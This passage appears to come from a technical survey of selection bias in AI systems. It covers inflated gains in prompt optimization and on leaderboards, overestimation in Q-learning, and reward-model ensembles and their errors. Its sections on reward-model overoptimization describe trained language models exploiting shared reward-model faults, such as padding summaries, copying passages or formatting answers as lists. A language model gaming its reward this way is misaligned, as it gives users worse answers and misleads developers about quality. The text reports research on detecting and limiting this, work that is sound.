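| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | +1.5 | 19.6 | +3.1 | 4.9 |

The final selection score was 13 to 20 points too high with 16 questions and 1 to 5 points too high with 256. On Banking77 with 16 questions, the selection score rose by 12.5 points during the run while held-out accuracy fell slightly. A newer model that started from a good instruction did no better. Its selection scores on 16 questions rose by 14.8 points on TREC and 11.7 on Banking77, but its held-out accuracy fell by 1.5 points on TREC and rose by only 0.2 on Banking77.

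### Error variance from individual questions

Comparing a new version with the current instruction question by question gives the error variance. A question scores +1 if only the new version leads to a correct answer, −1 if only the current instruction does, and 0 otherwise. The measured gain is the average score, and its error variance is v/n, where v is the variance of the scores and n is the number of questions. If the two instructions are about equally accurate but differ in correctness on 16% of questions, v is 0.16. The standard error of the measured gain is then √(0.16/16) = 0.1, or 10 percentage points, with 16 questions and 2.5 points with 256.

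Part of this error is the same for all four new versions, because the system compares them all with the same current instruction. If that instruction happens to do badly on the selection set, every new version looks better by the same amount. This baseline error distorts the comparison with the current instruction but doesn't change how the new versions rank against each other. An error that a panel of judges shares about one option, however, can change which option ranks highest, and its size can't be estimated from their scores.

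The question-by-question results can also be used to estimate the size of the baseline error. When two new versions are compared directly, the current instruction drops out of the calculation. Hu and Tang halve the per-question variance of the difference between the two versions to get v_cc, the part of v due to a single version. The rest, v − v_cc, is due to the baseline. In their runs v_cc was 44% to 60% of v, so the baseline accounted for roughly half of the error variance.

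Only the part specific to each version affects which one wins, so the system should multiply a winner's lead over its round's average by the weight s²/(s² + v_cc/n). Here s² is the variance of the true values within a round, which the system can estimate by subtracting v_cc/n from the variance of the measured gains. The table shows the correct weight when v_cc is 0.08.

| Questions | Weight if true values have a standard deviation of 7 points | Weight if it is 1 point |
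|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.49 | 0.02 |
| 64 | 0.80 | 0.07 |
| 256 | 0.94 | 0.24 |

Hu and Tang tested this correction on runs that had used 256 questions for selection. They drew 16 of those questions at random, used them to find each round's winner, and estimated the weight from the results up to that round. The winners' measured leads were off by 5.0 points on average before shrinkage and by 0.6 points after it. The conditions were favorable because the candidates came from runs that had selected on a much larger set.

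A single run's estimate of the weight was imprecise, with a standard deviation of 0.12 to 0.21 on a scale from 0 to 1. If the correct weight is 0.3, a run could easily estimate 0.15 or 0.45, and so shrink a 20-point lead to 3 or 9 points instead of 6. The estimates also tended to be too high when the candidates barely differed, which is when an agent most needs to shrink the lead.

The system faces a further difficulty when it predicts the true gain of a version it has accepted. Most new versions after the first round were harmful, and a harmful version is accepted only if chance makes its measured gain too high. Suppose a version's true effect is −10 points and its measured gain has a standard error of 10. The measured gain is unbiased overall, but when it is positive, it is too high by about 15 points on average. Correcting for this requires knowing how good new versions usually are.

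Hu and Tang used earlier pilot runs for that information and predicted that versions accepted in the first round on 16 questions would have gains overstated by 9.0 points on average. The observed average was 9.1, but there were large errors on individual tasks. On Banking77, for example, they predicted 7.0 points and the true figure was 12.9.

Over whole runs with 16 questions, shrinking every accepted gain cut the average overstatement of the total gain from 10.8 points to 0.7. But the typical error in a single run (the root-mean-square error) fell only from 15.5 points to 10.7, because shrinkage removed too much on TREC and too little on the other tasks. With 256 questions, shrinkage slightly increased the typical error, from 4.7 points to 5.3.

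A small anchor worked better when the selection set was small. Hu and Tang scored the starting instruction and a late one on an anchor of 64 questions that the system had never used for selection. This removed the bias and reduced the typical error to 5.7 points, using a tenth of the resources of a run with 16 questions. Similarly, a robot-control agent in *Self-Upgrading Embodied Agents* (2026) withdrew a change to itself when its results on reserved tasks did not confirm an earlier gain that had been within two standard errors of zero.

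### Better estimates did not produce better instructions

In principle, shrinkage should also improve decisions about whether to replace the current instruction. After the first round, only 4% to 39% of new versions were real improvements, so the system should require a measured gain well above zero, especially when the selection set is small. Greedy acceptance uses a threshold of zero regardless of the set's size.

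Hu and Tang compared greedy acceptance with three stricter rules. The Bayesian rule shrinks the measured gains, using pilot runs for the prior, and accepts a version only if both its shrunken and measured gains are positive. Select-then-confirm picks the winner on half of the selection set and requires it to beat the current instruction on the other half as well. The third rule is a standard significance test at the 5% level. The table gives the final held-out gains with 16 questions.

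| Task and model size | Greedy | Bayesian rule | Select-then-confirm | Significance test |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TREC, 1.5 billion parameters | +13.7 | +12.4 | +15.8 | +6.3 |
| TREC, 7 billion | +14.0 | +11.5 | +7.6 | +1.8 |
| Banking77, 1.5 billion | −0.6 | +0.5 | −2.3 | 0.0 |
| GSM8K, 1.5 billion | +1.5 | −4.3 | +1.1 | 0.0 |

None of the stricter rules beat greedy acceptance overall. The Bayesian rule ended 2.1 points lower on average, with a 95% interval from 4.3 points lower to 0.1 higher, and select-then-confirm ended 1.6 points lower. With 64 questions, the Bayesian rule was ahead in one setting and behind in three. It failed most clearly on GSM8K, where its prior came from a single pilot run.

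The Bayesian rule helped when Hu and Tang tested one decision at a time on fresh questions. With 16 questions, the average greedy decision lowered accuracy by 0.47 points, and the Bayesian rule did 0.77 points better, mainly because it accepted new versions in 8% of decisions, compared with 44% for greedy acceptance. It was no better at picking out the good versions, since about 59% of those it accepted were harmful, compared with 58% for greedy acceptance.

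The benefit may have disappeared in whole runs because they reuse the selection set. An instruction accepted partly by luck on 16 questions keeps its inflated score as long as the system tests on those questions. Suppose the current instruction has a true accuracy of 60% but scores 75% on the selection set. The system will reject a version with a true accuracy of 65% unless luck raises that version's score too. Reuse therefore makes greedy acceptance more cautious than it looks, and adding a stricter rule may reject too many real improvements.

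Some of the evidence fits this explanation, which Hu and Tang call lock-in. When a new version replaced an instruction that had already won on the same 16 questions, its gain was overstated by 5.2 points, compared with 9.7 in their model for fresh questions. In a small test with three runs per condition, drawing new questions every round doubled the number of replacements and lowered the final gain from 21.3 points to 14.4. But later versions may inherit some of the current instruction's luck, which would weaken the effect, and no experiment isolated the mechanism.

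*PACE* (ZayxShawn, 2026) is more favorable to strict rules. The PACE rule accepts a change only after enough questions have favored it over the current instruction. In a test with one large improvement hidden among mostly useless changes, PACE accepted only that improvement, while 30% to 42% of greedy acceptance's changes brought no benefit. Even so, the two rules raised average accuracy equally with a 1.5-billion-parameter model. PACE's average was higher with a 3-billion-parameter model, but the difference was within the variation between runs. When the available improvement was smaller, PACE gained 14 points and greedy acceptance gained 18. Strict rules prevent useless changes, but they also reject real improvements that are hard to detect.

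The choice of rule also matters little if most of the gain comes from one good proposal. In *Greedy Is a Strong Default* (2026), language models proposed settings for machine-learning systems, and most of the improvement on every task came in the first round. On one task, replacing greedy acceptance with simulated annealing, which sometimes accepts a worse option, changed the average test AUROC by 0.0001.

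### Leaderboards, configurations and prompt optimizers

Selection bias is smaller on public leaderboards, which usually test each model on many more tasks. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (*SOTA or Luck?*, 2026) estimated it by ranking models on random subsets of a benchmark's tasks. They measured how far each subset's winner scored above its own result on the full benchmark, then scaled the average gap down to estimate the bias at the benchmark's full size. Across 14 leaderboards, the top score was too high by an estimated 0.09 to 3.86 points, with the largest figure on a benchmark of only 50 tasks. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 software tasks, the estimate was 0.90 points. The top score there rose 13 times in 2025, and seven of those rises were smaller than the estimated bias.

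Xu and colleagues checked the correction by choosing winners on half of each benchmark's tasks and scoring them on the other half. It reduced the average error from 2.38 points to 0.73. This method needs no prior, but it needs results for individual tasks.

Testing every option on the same questions also reduces the bias, because no option benefits from an easier set. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (Viakhirev, Borodin and Mkrtchian, 2026) compared eight configurations of one language model on exam questions. When all eight answered the same 64 questions, the winner's score exceeded the best configuration's true accuracy by 3.1 points on average. When each answered its own 8 questions, the average excess was 18.9 points. The shared design needs no extra questions, but it takes eight times as many model runs.

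They also proved an upper limit on the bias when the agent knows the error variances but not the shape of the error distribution. With M options and unbiased errors whose variances add up to V, the winner's score exceeds the best option's true value by at most c√V on average. If the errors are independent, c is √((M − 1)/(2M)), and if no two are negatively correlated, c is (M − 1)/M. For four options with a standard error of 10 points each, the limits are 12.2 and 15 points. Independent normal errors would give at most 10.3 points. Neither constant can be smaller and still hold in every case, but in experiments with shared questions, the average highest error was typically only 37% of the limit.

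Programs that search for better prompts show the same bias. Hu and Tang tested GEPA, which revises a prompt by having a language model reflect on its failures. With 16 validation questions, GEPA appeared to gain 38.8 points on TREC when the real gain was 19.2, and 18.8 points on Banking77 when it was 1.2. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) found a smaller excess, 1.0 to 3.1 points on average, for eleven models tested on math and law questions. Part of this excess arises because the paper's reference value averages over several candidate prompts instead of using only the winner. For math prompts found by random search, the winner's score correctly showed whether tuning had beaten the default prompt in only 21 of 44 cases.

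Equal measured gains can deserve very different amounts of trust. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (Giummarra, Baglieri and colleagues, 2026) reports a gain of 6.0 points on competition math from each of two optimizers. SkillOpt tried 20 candidates on 50 problems, and a simulation with no real improvement produced a median gain of 6.2 points. On held-out problems, SkillOpt's gain fell to 0.4 points. GEPA fully tested only three candidates, on 100 problems. Its gain exceeded 4.9 points, the 95th percentile of its own simulation, and most of the gain remained on the held-out problems.

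A large gain in selection score does not guarantee better held-out performance. With another model, SkillOpt raised its selection score on a question-answering task by 15.6 points, but held-out performance fell by 3.2 points. In *Rethinking the Evaluation of Harness Evolution for Agents* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), agents revised their own harness, which is the prompts, tools and control code around the model. Choosing the best version on 10 tasks produced an average gain of 0.0 points on 34 new ones.

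### What makes this the favorable case

Even measured outcomes contain some noise. In *Phantom Gains*, Xu, Yan and colleagues (2026) tested an unchanged model twice on 200 math problems, taking one answer per problem each time. The model appeared to lose the ability to solve nine of them and gain the ability to solve six. Most of these changes came from the way the server processed several requests together. When the researchers judged each problem by 128 answers instead of one, only one change remained. They could do this because more answers were easy to generate and a computer could check them.

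Running more trials doesn't help when the test measures the wrong thing. In *The Little Scientist* (2026), agents wrote programs for a genomics benchmark and scored them on a simpler substitute. Choosing the top scorer from a larger pool of one-shot drafts lowered the score on the real benchmark, because a larger pool was more likely to contain a draft whose substitute score was far too high. Repeating the substitute test would have given that draft the same high score. Hu and Tang avoided this problem because they took their selection and held-out questions from the same collection and scored them the same way.

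Many decisions don't allow a direct test of every option, so the agent has to predict the results of the untried ones. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) examines studies that choose a policy this way and then use similar predictions to estimate its benefit. Nearly half of them cite the predictive model's accuracy to support the result. But neither accuracy nor calibration rules out a spurious gain, even when the data come from a randomized trial.

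A new instruction can be tested on 256 questions in a few minutes, and each answer is clearly right or wrong. But an agent that chooses a supplier for a company sees how one contract turns out, perhaps a year later, and may never learn how the other suppliers would have done.

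## Does disagreement among reward and value models reveal their errors?

When outcomes arrive late or not at all, an agent can still compare the estimates of several models. Researchers have done this longest in reinforcement learning, where an agent learns from experience how much reward its actions bring, and more recently with reward models that score language models' responses. Ensembles have often improved behavior in both fields, but that doesn't establish that disagreement among their members measures σ². The most direct test found only a weak relationship between the two.

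### Overestimation in Q-learning

Q-learning keeps an estimate Q(s, a) of the total future reward from taking action a in situation s, with later rewards counting for less. After each step the agent observes a reward r and a new situation s′, and it moves Q(s, a) toward a target:

target = r + γ × (the highest Q(s′, a′) among the next actions a′)

Here γ is a discount factor below 1. The highest estimate determines both the next action and the value assigned to it, so if that estimate has a large positive error, the error goes into the target.

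This can happen even when the errors aren't random or independent. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015) consider m actions with the same true value, where the errors in the estimates add up to zero and their squares average C. They prove that the highest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)). With two actions, for example, the errors must be +e and −e, so the highest estimate is too high by e. The overestimate is usually larger than this minimum. For ten actions with independent errors drawn uniformly between −1 and 1, it averages 9/11, or about 0.82.

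The bias then compounds because the agent uses each inflated value in the targets for earlier steps. Suppose every true value is 0, γ is 0.9, and every estimate has a fresh error of this kind. A bias of b at one step becomes 0.9 × (b + 0.82) at the step before it, and the bias settles at about 7.4.

Van Hasselt and colleagues tested whether this happens in practice by training DQN, a version of Q-learning that uses a deep neural network, on Atari games. They compared its value estimates with the rewards it later collected. The estimates were consistently too high in the six games they present. The overestimates were extreme in two of these games, and the agent's scores fell when the overestimation began. The games were deterministic, so chance events in the environment can't explain the errors.

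Double Q-learning reduces the bias by training two value functions on different experiences. One selects the next action and the other estimates its value. The same split gives an agent an unbiased forecast of its chosen option. Van Hasselt and colleagues adapted the idea with little extra computation by using an older copy of the same network as the second estimator. The copy's errors resemble the original's, so some overestimation remains. In *Deep Double Q-learning*, Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025) trained two value functions instead. Their agent overestimated less than the version with the older copy and outperformed it on 47 of 57 Atari games.

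*Addressing Function Approximation Error in Actor-Critic Methods* (Fujimoto, van Hoof and Meger, 2018) reports that in simulated robot control, the older copy of the value network was too similar to the current one to help much. Fujimoto and colleagues instead trained two value networks, called critics, and used the lower estimate in the training target. If the critics' errors are independent and normal with a mean of zero and a standard deviation of s, the lower estimate averages 0.56s below the true value. The rule therefore lowers an action's estimate by an average of 0.56 when s is 1 and 1.69 when s is 3. This favors actions with reliable estimates without calculating a variance. It can also make estimates too low, but Fujimoto and colleagues prefer this to overestimation because the agent avoids actions it underrates and so tends not to spread those errors to other estimates.

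The size of the deduction depends only on errors the two critics don't share. In this method, both critics learn from the same stored experiences and targets. If both overrate an action by 5, the lower estimate is also 5 too high.

### Building an ensemble and penalizing its spread

An agent with several reward or value models can measure the spread of their estimates. The members of a deep ensemble have the same design and training data but start from different random weights, set by a number called the seed. In a bootstrapped ensemble, each member also trains on its own random resample of the data. Many settings of a network's weights fit the training data about equally well but can give different predictions for new cases. Researchers hope that members will agree where data are plentiful and disagree where they are scarce. To save computation, some ensembles share most of one network and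 have separate final layers, called heads.

The agent then scores each action by the mean estimate minus λ times the spread, which is usually the standard deviation of the members' estimates. In the earlier example, A had an estimate of 10 and an error variance of 9, while B had an estimate of 7 and an error variance of 1. Suppose the spread equals the standard deviation of the error, which is 3 for A and 1 for B. With λ = 1, the scores are 7 for A and 6 for B, so the agent takes A. With λ = 2, they are 4 and 5, so it takes B.

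Shrinkage computes its weight from τ² and σ², but researchers usually choose the penalty's λ by trying several values. Shrinkage also raises an estimate that is below the prior mean, while the penalty lowers every estimate on which the members disagree.

### Why each member needs its own training target

A penalty for disagreement can turn into a bonus if an ensemble's members train on the same targets. In *Why So Pessimistic?*, Ghasemipour, Gu and Nachum (2022) studied agents that learn only from a fixed set of recordings. Many earlier methods trained all the members toward one target, which already included the penalty for the next step. In an independent ensemble, each member trains toward a target that uses only its own estimate of the next step, and the agent applies the penalty after training.

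The difference matters because changing a network's estimate for one action also changes its estimates for others, sometimes in the opposite direction. Suppose that, before the agent carries values back from later steps, the spread is 0.5 for action X and 1 for action Y, and that lowering the target that depends on Y by 1 raises the estimate for X by 0.8. With λ = 1 and shared targets, the estimate for X falls by 0.5 for its own spread but rises by 0.8 because of the penalty on Y, a net bonus of 0.3. With independent targets, each member carries its own errors through training. If the errors for X and Y are independent, the final spread for X is √(0.5² + 0.8²), or 0.94. The estimate for X falls by that amount, and because a spread can't be negative, this penalty can never become a bonus.

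Ghasemipour and colleagues proved the general result for extremely wide neural networks, then looked for the problem in 1,000 small random examples. They discarded the examples in which the calculation might not converge, and 221 of the rest contained at least one bonus.

They also tested ensembles on recordings of a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. On two versions of the largest maze, 64 separate networks with independent targets scored 72.6 and 71.4, compared with 39.6 and 47.5 for a leading earlier method. Ensembles with shared targets failed completely on the maze tasks, although the code for shared and independent targets differed by only two lines. Ensembles that shared most of one network needed less computation but failed with most settings.

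These scores measure how well the robot moved, not how closely the spread matched the errors. The best settings multiplied the spread by 4 or 8, which would be extremely cautious if the spread were the true standard deviation of a normally distributed error. The spread may therefore have been much too small, although a large multiplier could have helped for other reasons. When the recordings covered only a narrow range of behavior, the method could also need a separate penalty on actions missing from the data.

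### Does the spread track a reward model's errors?

The same question applies to reward models for language models. Developers usually build a reward model by taking a language model that has already learned from a large amount of text (pretraining) and training it further on people's choices between pairs of responses (fine-tuning). An ensemble of models fine-tuned from copies of the same pretrained model therefore starts with much in common.

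Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested such an ensemble on comparisons between summaries of Reddit posts. Each member began as a copy of the same pretrained model with a new, randomly initialized final layer. Gleave and Irving fine-tuned every layer of each member, and for each member, every comparison had a 50% chance of counting double and otherwise didn't count.

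They first used the spread for active learning, in which a program selects the examples that humans will label. It could select 4,096 comparisons from a pool of about 93,000. Selecting those with the largest spread didn't produce a significantly more accurate reward model than selecting at random, though it should have if the spread revealed what the models hadn't learned.

That result alone doesn't show that the spread is a poor guide to error, since all the comparisons might have been about equally informative. Gleave and Irving therefore ran a second test, in which they trained one model on all the human data and treated its predicted preference probabilities as the truth. They then trained ensembles on labels drawn at random from those probabilities and measured how far each ensemble's prediction was from the true probability.

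The rank correlation between spread and error was about 0.25 with three ensemble members and peaked at 0.36 with 42 members. At 0.36, spread explains about 13% of the variation in error. If spread and error are jointly normal, then of two randomly chosen comparisons, the one with the larger spread has the larger error about 62% of the time, versus 50% by chance.

The ensemble's average predictions were still well calibrated. But this didn't show which individual predictions were wrong, as with the forecaster who gives every task the same chance.

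Gleave and Irving suspect that the ensemble members were too similar because they came from one pretrained model. They note that a similar method had improved active learning in about three quarters of earlier robot and Atari tasks. Their own test covered only summarization, so it doesn't establish how closely disagreement tracks error in other tasks.

### Ensembles can still improve the policy

When developers train a language model, called the policy, to maximize a reward model's score, the score often keeps rising after the real quality of the responses has begun to fall. Researchers call this overoptimization. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (Coste, Anwar and colleagues, 2023) tested whether an ensemble could prevent it.

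They used a reward model with 7 billion parameters as the source of true values. It labeled about 46,000 pairs of responses, from which they trained five much smaller reward models. The five used the same labels but differed in the random weights of their final layers and in the order of the data. Coste and colleagues compared three ways to combine the scores:

- the mean
- the lowest score, also called the worst case
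- the mean minus λ times the variance

In one set of tests, the language model wrote up to 12,500 responses to each prompt and the ensemble picked the one it scored highest. With reward models of 44 million parameters, all three rules improved the true score of the chosen responses by about 30% over the average for a single reward model. When Coste and colleagues reversed 25% of the labels at random to imitate disagreement among human raters, the improvement rose to as much as 75%. With these noisy labels, choosing by the mean eventually led to overoptimization, but the other two rules avoided it.

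Coste and colleagues also used the scores to train the language model by reinforcement learning. On their own, the worst-case and variance-penalized scores only reduced overoptimization. Adding a small penalty for moving away from the original language model eliminated it, with no notable loss of quality. With a single reward model, this penalty had to be 20 times larger to have the same effect, and quality suffered. Most reasonable values of λ worked well, so the method didn't require a precise estimate of the size of the errors.

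Random label noise is an especially favorable case for an ensemble. When Coste and colleagues reversed a quarter of the labels, the variance among the members was much higher from the start, so the noise had added errors that differed between members. Averaging reduces such errors. But people's mistakes can be systematic. Gleave and Irving describe an earlier project in which hurried raters apparently preferred summaries copied from the article, and the model learned to copy the opening sentences. Every member of an ensemble trained on those labels would learn the same preference.

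### Pretraining seeds and fine-tuning seeds

Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, tested Gleave and Irving's suspicion that ensemble members are too similar when they share a pretrained model. At each of three sizes, they pretrained five language models with different seeds and fine-tuned each one five times, which gave them 25 reward models per task and size. This let them compare ensembles whose members had different pretraining with ensembles whose members differed only in fine-tuning.

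Reward models of the same size had almost the same accuracy on ordinary test data, but their scores differed more on responses that one of them had selected as best. In one test, a large reward model selected the best of 64 summaries and gave its selections an average score of 2.88. Other models with the same pretraining gave them 2.63, and models with different pretraining gave them 2.35. Comparing models with the same pretraining therefore showed less than half of the gap found with different pretraining (0.25 out of 0.53). The full overestimate may be larger still, because all the models were trained on the same human comparisons.

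The table shows how often the response chosen by each method beat one from the original language model, according to a still larger reward model. Each ensemble had five members. They chose from 64 summaries or 32 dialogue responses.

| Method | Summaries, 220 million parameters | Summaries, 3 billion | Dialogue, 3 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single reward model | 68.5% | 85.3% | 77.9% |
| Different fine-tuning, mean | 70.0% | 87.3% | 80.5% |
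| Different fine-tuning, mean minus spread | 70.3% | 87.2% | 78.8% |
| Different pretraining, mean | 72.1% | 90.0% | 81.6% |
| Different pretraining, mean minus spread | 73.1% | 89.5% | 79.7% |

Different pretraining helped in every column. Subtracting the spread helped slightly with the smallest models but lowered the results with the largest, and on dialogue it removed at least half of the ensemble's advantage. Most of the benefit came from averaging, which doesn't require the spread to be informative.

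The larger reward model was trained on the same human comparisons as the ensembles, so it may have shared some of their errors. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore repeated part of the evaluation with PaLM 2, a general language model that had not been trained on those comparisons. Its ratings also favored ensembles over single reward models, but they showed more cases in which further training made the responses worse.

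Some faults appeared in every member of the ensemble. After training on the dialogue scores, the language model wrote about half of its answers as lists, although lists made up only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the human data. When the model was trained for summary quality, its summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages. When it was trained for factual accuracy, its summaries became short and left out numbers. All five reward models favored each of these changes, so disagreement among them did little to reveal the faults. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that training had moved the responses far from the human data, where the reward models all extrapolated in the same wrong direction.

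### More recent measurements and cheaper estimates

Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2025), in *Towards Reliable, Uncertainty-Aware Alignment*, measured the disagreement among ten reward models. All ten were heads on a single frozen network, with 20,480 trainable weights in total, although the paper describes them as independently trained. On four sets of test prompts, the variance of their scores for the same response averaged more than 4. The gap between the scores for a preferred and a rejected response also varied considerably, so the heads differed in more than their baselines.

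That is a lot of disagreement for models that differ only in their final layer. Some of the variance may be left over from the heads' random starting weights, because Banerjee and colleagues trained them for just half a pass through the data at a low learning rate. Disagreement among the heads also can't reveal errors in the network they share. If that network represents a good and a bad response in the same way, each head will give the two responses the same score.

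Banerjee and colleagues used the variance to train GPT-2, a small language model, and judged the results with a larger reward model. Their method penalized moving away from the original model more heavily for responses with higher variance. They trained 80 policies this way and 80 with an ordinary penalty. The two groups' average rewards were statistically the same, at 0.34 and 0.31, but only 5% of the variance-aware policies did worse than the original model, compared with 29% of the ordinary ones.

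The lower risk doesn't prove that the variance identified the right responses. Their algorithm multiplies the ordinary penalty by the variance, and the variances were mostly well above 1, so the penalty was probably stronger overall. A penalty that was equally strong for every response might also have reduced the risk. In their other tests, a language model gave a range of possible scores for each response, and they defined the true value as the middle of that range, so those tests can't show whether the ranges reflected real errors.

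A single reward model can also provide an error estimate, with much less computation than separate networks. *RewardUQ* (2026) compares ensembles with one such method, the Laplace approximation, which estimates how precisely the training data determine a model's weights. Suppose the final layer computes a score w · z, where z is the network's numerical representation of a response and w is a list of weights. If the uncertainty about w has a covariance matrix S, the variance of the score is zᵀSz. This variance is large when z differs from the training examples in ways that make the score depend on poorly determined weights. When applied only to the final layer, the method has the same limitation as the ten heads, because it ignores uncertainty about z.

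Some other reward models predict a mean and a variance for each response. The learned variance represents noise in the ratings, such as disagreement among people. It corresponds to the spread of outcomes rather than the error in the estimate.

*RewardUQ* found that a model's size and starting point affected performance most. Most earlier work had started from a general pretrained model, and would probably have done better with one already tuned to score responses. *RewardUQ* judges each method by its accuracy and by whether its upper and lower limits on a preference probability fit the observed frequencies. Limits of 0% and 100% would always pass the second test, so it also rewards confident predictions that are correct and penalizes those that are wrong. Human preference labels can reveal these failures, but not the full error variance when each comparison has only one label.

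### Better choices with a misleading spread

An ensemble can improve an agent's choices even when its spread is a poor estimate of σ². Suppose the true values of ten actions have a variance of 4, and five models rate them with a shared error of variance 3 and individual errors of variance 1, like the earlier panel of judges that mostly make the same errors. If the agent picks the action that one model rates highest, that action is worth 2.18 more than the prior mean on average. Picking the action with the highest mean rating across all five models raises this to 2.29, because averaging cuts the error variance from 4 to 3.2.

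The spread reflects only the individual part, so it suggests an error variance of about 1. The ensemble helps the agent choose a better action, but if the agent uses this number for shrinkage, it will expect its choice to be worth 3.30 more than the prior mean, when the true average is 2.29.

Checking estimates against past cases with known values could correct the average size of the spread, and in this example would give an error variance of 3.2. But multiplying every spread by the same factor doesn't change which estimates look most uncertain, and in Gleave and Irving's test that ranking was only weakly related to the errors.

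A correction can also become outdated if the agent trains on the penalized score. In the noisy-label experiment by Coste and colleagues, the variance among reward models grew about 2.5-fold when the language model trained on their mean score, but only about 20% when it trained with the variance penalty. The penalty steered the language model toward responses on which the reward models agreed. Some of those responses may have been good, and others may have had faults that every reward model missed. A correction based on responses from before training would not account for this shift in the responses.

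## What does agreement among language models' answers show?

A language-model agent can get a spread of estimates without training an ensemble, either by asking one model the same question many times or by asking several existing models. Both methods take little compute and don't require known outcomes, so developers often try them first.

### Sampling one model

A language model picks each word at random from a probability distribution, so repeated runs can reach different answers. A setting called temperature controls how much they vary. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) introduced self-consistency, a method that has a model reason through a question many times and takes the most common final answer. With 40 samples per question, it raised one large model's accuracy on grade-school math problems from 56.5% to 74.4%. The model also tended to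 be right more often when more of its samples agreed, so the paper proposed using low agreement as a sign of uncertainty.

Counting matching answers is harder when the answers are sentences. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, tested with ten samples per question, groups answers by meaning. Two answers belong to the same group if each implies the other. If a share pᵢ of the answers falls in group i, then

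semantic entropy = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ

If ten answers all have the same meaning, their semantic entropy is 0. If seven have one meaning, two have another and one has a third, it is 0.80. Across 30 combinations of models and tasks, semantic entropy predicted which answers were wrong with an average AUROC of 0.790, compared with 0.691 for entropy based on exact wording.

Farquhar and colleagues designed the method to catch arbitrary errors, which change from one sample to the next. They note that it doesn't help when a model is consistently wrong, such as when it has learned a common misconception. Its usefulness therefore depends on how much of a model's error varies between samples.

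### An experiment with numerical estimates

Value estimates are numbers, so the closest evidence comes from questions with numerical answers. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) tested fifteen open-weight models on 529 Fermi problems, which ask for quantities that people can only estimate, such as how much coffee the participants drank at a conference. Each model answered each problem hundreds of times, giving 2.51 million answers in total. Fortuna and Bertalanič measured errors in powers of ten, so an estimate of 1,000 for a true value of 100 has an error of 1. The median answer was off by a factor of about 70.

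They took a model's average error on a question as the shared error, and each answer's deviation from that average as the individual error. For the median model, the shared error made up 90.6% of the error variance across questions. The individual errors were almost uncorrelated between samples, so averaging removed them, but they were only a small part of the total error. Averaging thirty answers reduced the typical error by a median of 1.7%, and by 5.4% at most. The reduction would have been 74% to 79% if each model's answers had been right on average for every question.

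Suppose an agent with errors like these averages thirty of its own estimates and uses the standard error of the average as its uncertainty. If each estimate has an error variance of 1, then 0.906 of that is shared across the estimates and 0.094 is individual. The agent sees only the individual part, so it divides 0.094 by thirty and gets an error variance of about 0.003 for the average. The true error variance of the average is 0.906 + 0.003, or 0.909, which is about 290 times as large.

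If the true values also have a variance of 1 and are independent of the errors, the correct shrinkage weight is 1/(1 + 0.909), or 0.52. The agent would use 0.997 and barely shrink its estimate. Taking more samples would make the mismatch worse, because the standard error would keep falling while the true error variance stayed above 0.9.

The spread also depends on settings that barely affect accuracy. In a test on four of the models, raising the temperature from 0.4 to 1.0 more than quadrupled the typical spread but changed the error of the average of ten answers by at most about 1%. An agent that used the spread to measure its uncertainty would get very different figures for estimates that were about equally accurate.

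Debate had the opposite effect on the spread. Teams of five copies of a model saw one another's answers and revised their own twice. Before the debate, the middle three answers typically spanned a factor of about 1.6, and afterwards only about 1.03, a 93% drop in spread on the logarithmic scale. The shared error was unchanged, with a standard deviation of 2.64 powers of ten before and after. In a second experiment, copies that revised their answers without seeing any others improved at least as much, although their spread grew. Seeing other answers produced the agreement, while the small gain came from revising. (A software fault altered some of the numbers that the copies saw, but leaving out the affected teams didn't change these results.)

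The shared errors were partly predictable. All fifteen models overestimated quantities below about two million and underestimated larger ones, so their estimates were already compressed toward a central value, as if by shrinkage. But the linear correction that Fortuna and Bertalanič fitted using known answers compressed the estimates further. On new questions, it removed the models' overall bias but left the error specific to each question as large as before.

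The models had between 3 and 72 billion parameters, and eleven of them had fewer than 15 billion. Fortuna and Bertalanič turned off extended reasoning in the models that had it, and they did not test frontier models. The questions were also extreme, with true answers from 10⁻²⁹ to 10⁹⁰. On 15 questions about the number of objects in a container, the shared part was 76%, and one model's error fell by 21.7% when it averaged thirty answers. Even at 76%, the standard error would understate the error variance about a hundredfold.

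### Unanimous and wrong

Rescaling the spread with a few known answers helps only if the spread is larger where the errors are larger. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) tested this for questions with one correct answer. Students in a graduate course ran OpenAI's GPT-4.1 models, released in 2025, on science questions and competition math, taking 50 samples each time. The rank correlation between agreement and a correct majority answer ranged from 0.20 to 0.59. The largest model's answers agreed most often, but it was no more accurate on the science questions than the next largest. At least 80% of its samples gave the same answer in 77% of cases, and that answer was wrong in 48% of those cases. Claude Opus 4.7, a newer model from another company, reached 80% agreement on 88% of 48 science questions and was wrong on 36% of those high-agreement questions.

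Some of this agreement came from the format of the questions. When Ding shuffled the four options, GPT-4.1's majority answer kept the same content on only 56% of the questions. A few of the official answers may also be wrong, which would make the models look worse than they are.

Larger models may leave a greater share of their errors undetectable by sampling. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) call an error self-consistent if the model's standard answer and 15 further samples all have the same wrong meaning. In two families of models with up to 72 billion parameters, errors that varied across samples became much rarer as the models grew, but self-consistent errors did not. Semantic entropy distinguished correct answers from varying errors with an AUROC of 0.82 to 0.92. For self-consistent errors, the AUROC was 0.36 to 0.54. This is roughly what the definition implies,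 since answers that never vary in meaning have an entropy of zero.

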